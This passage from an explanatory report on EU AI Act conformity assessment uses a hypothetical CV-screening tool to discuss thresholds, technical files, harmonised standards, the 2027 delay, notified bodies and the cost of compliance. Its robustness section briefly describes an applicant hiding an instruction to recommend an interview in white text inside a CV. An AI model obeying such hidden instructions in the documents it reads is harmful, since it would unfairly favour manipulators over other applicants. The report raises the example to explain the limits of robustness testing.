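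The X-ray company discussed earlier would normally need a notified body because its software is a medical device, but a company selling a hiring tool would not. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with other uses of AI. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law.

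### A tool for sorting job applicants

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads CVs and sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject". The vendor first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications, with an exemption for some minor tasks, such as converting CVs into a common format. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would do a job, can never use the exemption, so the vendor's tool is high-risk. A vendor that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, which New York's law does not require.

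Next, the vendor sets its thresholds and tests the tool. Say the test covers 2,000 applicants who are qualified for the job, of whom 100 have foreign diplomas. The tool wrongly rejects 1% of those with domestic diplomas and 20% of those with foreign ones:

- domestic diplomas: 1,900 × 0.01 = 19
- foreign diplomas: 100 × 0.20 = 20
- total: 39 / 2,000 = 1.95%

The tool passes if the vendor's threshold was 2% of all qualified applicants, but fails if it was 5% for each group. Article 9 leaves that choice to the vendor, much as NIST's framework left it to the two lenders. But an authority has more grounds to challenge the vendor here than a Texas judge would, because the vendor must reduce risks as far as technically feasible and Article 10 requires it to check its data for bias that could lead to discrimination. If the vendor could easily have halved the 20%, staying under 2% overall is not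 a good defence.

The vendor also adds a fallback plan. If more than 5% of a day's CVs are unreadable to the tool, a simple program outside the model stops all rejections and queues every application for a recruiter. This is a sensible safe state because a delay usually harms applicants less than an unexplained rejection. Staff test the plan by uploading a batch of damaged files and checking that the tool rejects nobody.

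The vendor then compiles the technical file. It describes the tool's purpose, design, training data, human oversight and risk management, and lists the standards the vendor followed. It also contains the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

In the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control, the vendor checks three things:

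1. Its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as testing procedures, record-keeping and staff responsibilities.
2. The file shows that the tool meets the requirements.
3. The way the vendor designed the tool, and the way it will monitor it, match the file.

If all three are in order, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the file for ten years. No one outside the company has to read the file before the first employer uses the tool.

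The vendor must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool, and replacing the underlying model would probably qualify. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so if the tool illegally rejected women, that could count.

### What authorities can do afterwards

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. They can demand the file and the training and test data, and can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. If a tool breaks the rules, they can order the vendor to fix it or take it off the market. Anyone may complain to them. If the vendor also developed the general-purpose model inside its tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool instead. The AI Office can search the vendor's premises in the EU, question its staff and impose daily penalties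 until it complies.

The maximum fine, as for general-purpose models, is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the smaller category. This reduced the maximum fine for a vendor with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

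A sales ban could easily cost such a vendor more than the fine. But both penalties depend on an authority finding the problem, and several countries were late in setting up their authorities.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act does not specify what an "appropriate" level of robustness is or how to measure it. It leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a legal advantage. The first under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management, and it took more than three years:

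1. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects, including risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment itself.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, known as JTC 21, wrote a draft, which went to national standards bodies for comment in October 2025.
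3. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text in June 2026, as reported in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July.
4. The Commission then cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

The fourth step creates the presumption of conformity. An authority must presume that a provider who follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements.

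Suppose an authority doubts that a vendor of hiring software has a proper procedure for handling design changes. If the vendor has followed EN 18286, the authority has to show why that is not enough. If the vendor uses its own procedure, it has to persuade the authority that the procedure meets Article 17. Either approach can comply with the law, but the second requires more explanation and carries a greater risk of error. The presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard is rebuttable, so a vendor cannot use it to defend a tool that plainly discriminates.

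EN 18286 covers the vendor's organisation, so it does not help the vendor show that its tool is robust. There is also some doubt about how the presumption of conformity applies to it, because the European Commission's request for the standards described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, while quality management is in Article 17. But the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption that also covers the provider's other obligations, which suggests that legislators wanted the presumption to apply to standards like EN 18286.

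### What the drafts require

The other standards are still unfinished. The most important for risk is prEN 18228, published in draft in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft would require a provider to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk, then evaluate each remaining risk and the combined effect of those risks, but it does not specify acceptable levels. Under this wording, the hiring vendor could still choose between its 2% and 5% thresholds, though it would need evidence for its choice.

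Advice on setting these criteria for fundamental rights is in an annex that providers do not have to follow. This is understandable, since it is much harder to agree on an acceptable rate of wrongful rejections than on how strong a cable must be. As a result, the presumption of conformity may cover two vendors with very different ideas of what is acceptable.

The draft's chapter on testing covers test plans, trials in real-world conditions and reports. The draft has no chapter on fall-back plans, but a provider could adopt such a plan to control risk, as under Article 15. A separate draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, the part of the law that deals with halting a system.

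Robustness also has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-2. Until the Commission cites a final version, no harmonised standard sets out how the hiring vendor should alter CVs to test its tool, or how many errors the tool may make. The vendor has to decide both and justify its choices in the file.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a vendor the same presumption, even if the certifier is accredited. The presumption applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal for this purpose, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, attached the same condition to all European standards for the Act in a 2024 brief.

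ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines "quality" as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks to the organisation. If the hiring vendor's main worry is losing customers, its ISO/IEC 42001 risk register could reflect that, although the standard also requires the vendor to assess effects on people. Under the Act, the vendor must put the risks to applicants first, even if no customer complains.

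The certificate is still useful preparation. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 to map their existing system to the Act's obligations, and the October 2025 draft includes a table matching the two standards. The vendor can reuse its internal audits and staff training records, for example, but has to add what the Act specifically requires, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

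### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline, then missed an extended one in August 2025. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but that cannot be right, because members did not approve the text until 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

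The European Union gave the missing standards and the late establishment of national authorities as main reasons for the delay. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out alone what the law required, at greater cost and with a greater risk of error. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so a slow standards committee cannot postpone the rules indefinitely, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

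If that happens, the hiring vendor can still assess itself, but without the presumption of conformity. A maker of face recognition software would have to go to a notified body. The original Act (European Union, 2024) also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these give the same presumption.

The 16-month delay can have effects that last much longer, because the rules do not cover systems already on sale when they start unless the provider later makes a significant change to the design. If the vendor launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new employers for years without the conformity assessment it would have needed had it launched a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for private employers. The exemption gives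 vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes, including some that would make a tool fairer.

### What the PIP implants reveal about notified bodies

The best-known failure of a notified body is a reason for caution about sending every high-risk system to one. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

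TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

A patient sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. That is a weak safeguard against fraud, because a competent fraudster will hide the evidence before an announced visit. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's liability, until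 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent in 2021.

The PIP case shows that an outside assessor may add little if it reads the manufacturer's documents but never tests the product. PIP also chose and paid its assessor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old arrangement there. The case does not support self-assessment, since PIP would have approved its own implants.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem. A notified body that assesses a biometric system may demand the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. But later audits need only be "periodic", and the Act does not require any to be unannounced. EU medical device law, reformed after the PIP scandal, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. That rule will apply to AI in medical devices but not to face recognition software.

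### Whether self-assessment under penalty is much stronger

The hiring vendor, like a company using ALTAI, judges its own work. It has a commercial interest in passing its own tool, and no one is likely to examine its file unless something goes wrong. Sceptics can fairly ask what the law adds, especially since New York City's binding law had little visible effect.

Even so, the two kinds of self-assessment differ. When the developers of AgeX, the dental X-ray system, scored it under ALTAI, no authority could ask what tests supported the result. The hiring vendor has to keep signed test reports for ten years, and showing an authority false ones is a separate offence. Employees who sign a report know that an investigator may read it, which should make at least some of them more careful.

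The register may turn out to be even more useful, because it gives EU authorities the kind of list that New York's enforcers lack. Suppose 1,000 hiring tools are on the register and authorities examine 50 at random each year. The chance that they examine a given tool at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With five inspections a year, the chance falls to about 5%, and a careless vendor might reasonably take the risk. Self-assessment under the Act is therefore much stronger than a voluntary check if authorities inspect regularly, but only slightly stronger if they do not. Legislators gave authorities the power to inspect, but the number of inspections will depend on national budgets.

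### Whether private committees should define legal duties

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, objects that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei are deeply involved in writing the AI standards, while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and short of money. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Kroet that this was the first time standard-setting had been used to implement requirements on fundamental rights and bias.

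Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process by saying that transparency is a basic principle for standards bodies and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. But outsiders cannot use a code of conduct to find out who proposed weakening a requirement.

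Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group said that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, do not publish minutes and do not represent interests in a balanced way. The Ombudsman called these transparency questions significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

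Defenders of the system can point out that few officials know how to test a neural network, and that the people who do mostly work for companies. Consumers also have some say, since the European consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and no provider has to follow one. But following one is usually the safest and cheapest way to comply, so most companies will probably treat it as the law.

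The expertise argument is convincing for technical questions, such as how to measure accuracy, but much weaker for political ones, such as how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject. In the risk-management draft, the committee has avoided that political question by leaving it to each provider. Each company may therefore set its own acceptable level of discrimination, whereas critics had feared that industry would set it in a closed committee. Publishing minutes and membership lists would be worthwhile but would not change this. The Commission could change it by setting minimum levels for particular uses in common specifications, although at present it can write these only if the standards are late or inadequate.

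### Whether anyone can certify robustness

A conformity assessment shares the limits of the fixed tests discussed under AI Verify, and it also has to end in a yes or no. Suppose the hiring vendor alters 3,000 CVs from qualified applicants, changing the layout or adding spelling mistakes, and the tool wrongly rejects none of them. The vendor can then be 95% confident that the error rate for such alterations is below 0.1%. If the tool handles a million similar CVs from qualified applicants a year, it could still wrongly reject nearly 1,000.

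The figure also applies only to the alterations the vendor tried. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to recommend an interview in white text on a white background. If the vendor tested for that trick in January, someone may publish a better one in March, and the tool the vendor approved would then be less safe to use even though it had not changed.

A provider can support a limited claim about robustness, for example that a given version had an error rate below 1% on specified kinds of damaged input, and that a tester with a week and full access to the model failed to manipulate it. Engineers similarly approve bridges for a stated load. This evidence does not show that a system is safe against anything an attacker might invent, and a CE mark would give false reassurance if read that way. Article 15 leaves room for limited claims because it requires an "appropriate" level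 of robustness.

The draft risk standard defines the "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research, which could weaken such tests. A vendor might argue that attacks tailored to its defences are still research, and test only with an old public set of attacks. This would be a poor reading of the law, which specifically requires measures against inputs designed to fool a model. The robustness standard could prevent this reading by requiring tests with tailored attacks.

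### Whether the burden is justified

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5% and 9% of the system's value in total. The estimate was based on an earlier version of the law and excluded the cost of a new quality management system, which could be far higher for a small company. In 2026, legislators accepted that the burden was heavier than expected.

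The burden of compliance on the hiring vendor depends largely on how many applications its tool handles. If the vendor spends €300,000 on compliance and the tool handles a million applications, the cost is 30 cents per application, which seems modest for checking a decision that can affect someone's income for years. If a start-up spends the same amount and handles 10,000 applications, the cost is €30 each, and it may give up or sell to a larger competitor. Applicants would then face fewer tools, and an error in any one of them would affect more people.

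The 2026 amendment simplifies documents for smaller companies and lowers the maximum fines for small mid-caps. Simpler documents are easy to defend if the tests stay the same. A wrongful rejection harms an applicant just as much when the vendor is small. Lower fines are harder to justify on grounds of cost, because a company that complies pays no fines.

Finished standards would probably save companies more than either change. Vendors could budget for tests if they knew which ones to run. If they have to guess, they may pay lawyers to defend a weak test or run many tests that no authority would have asked for. Every vendor still has to guess which robustness tests to run, a year before the rules apply.
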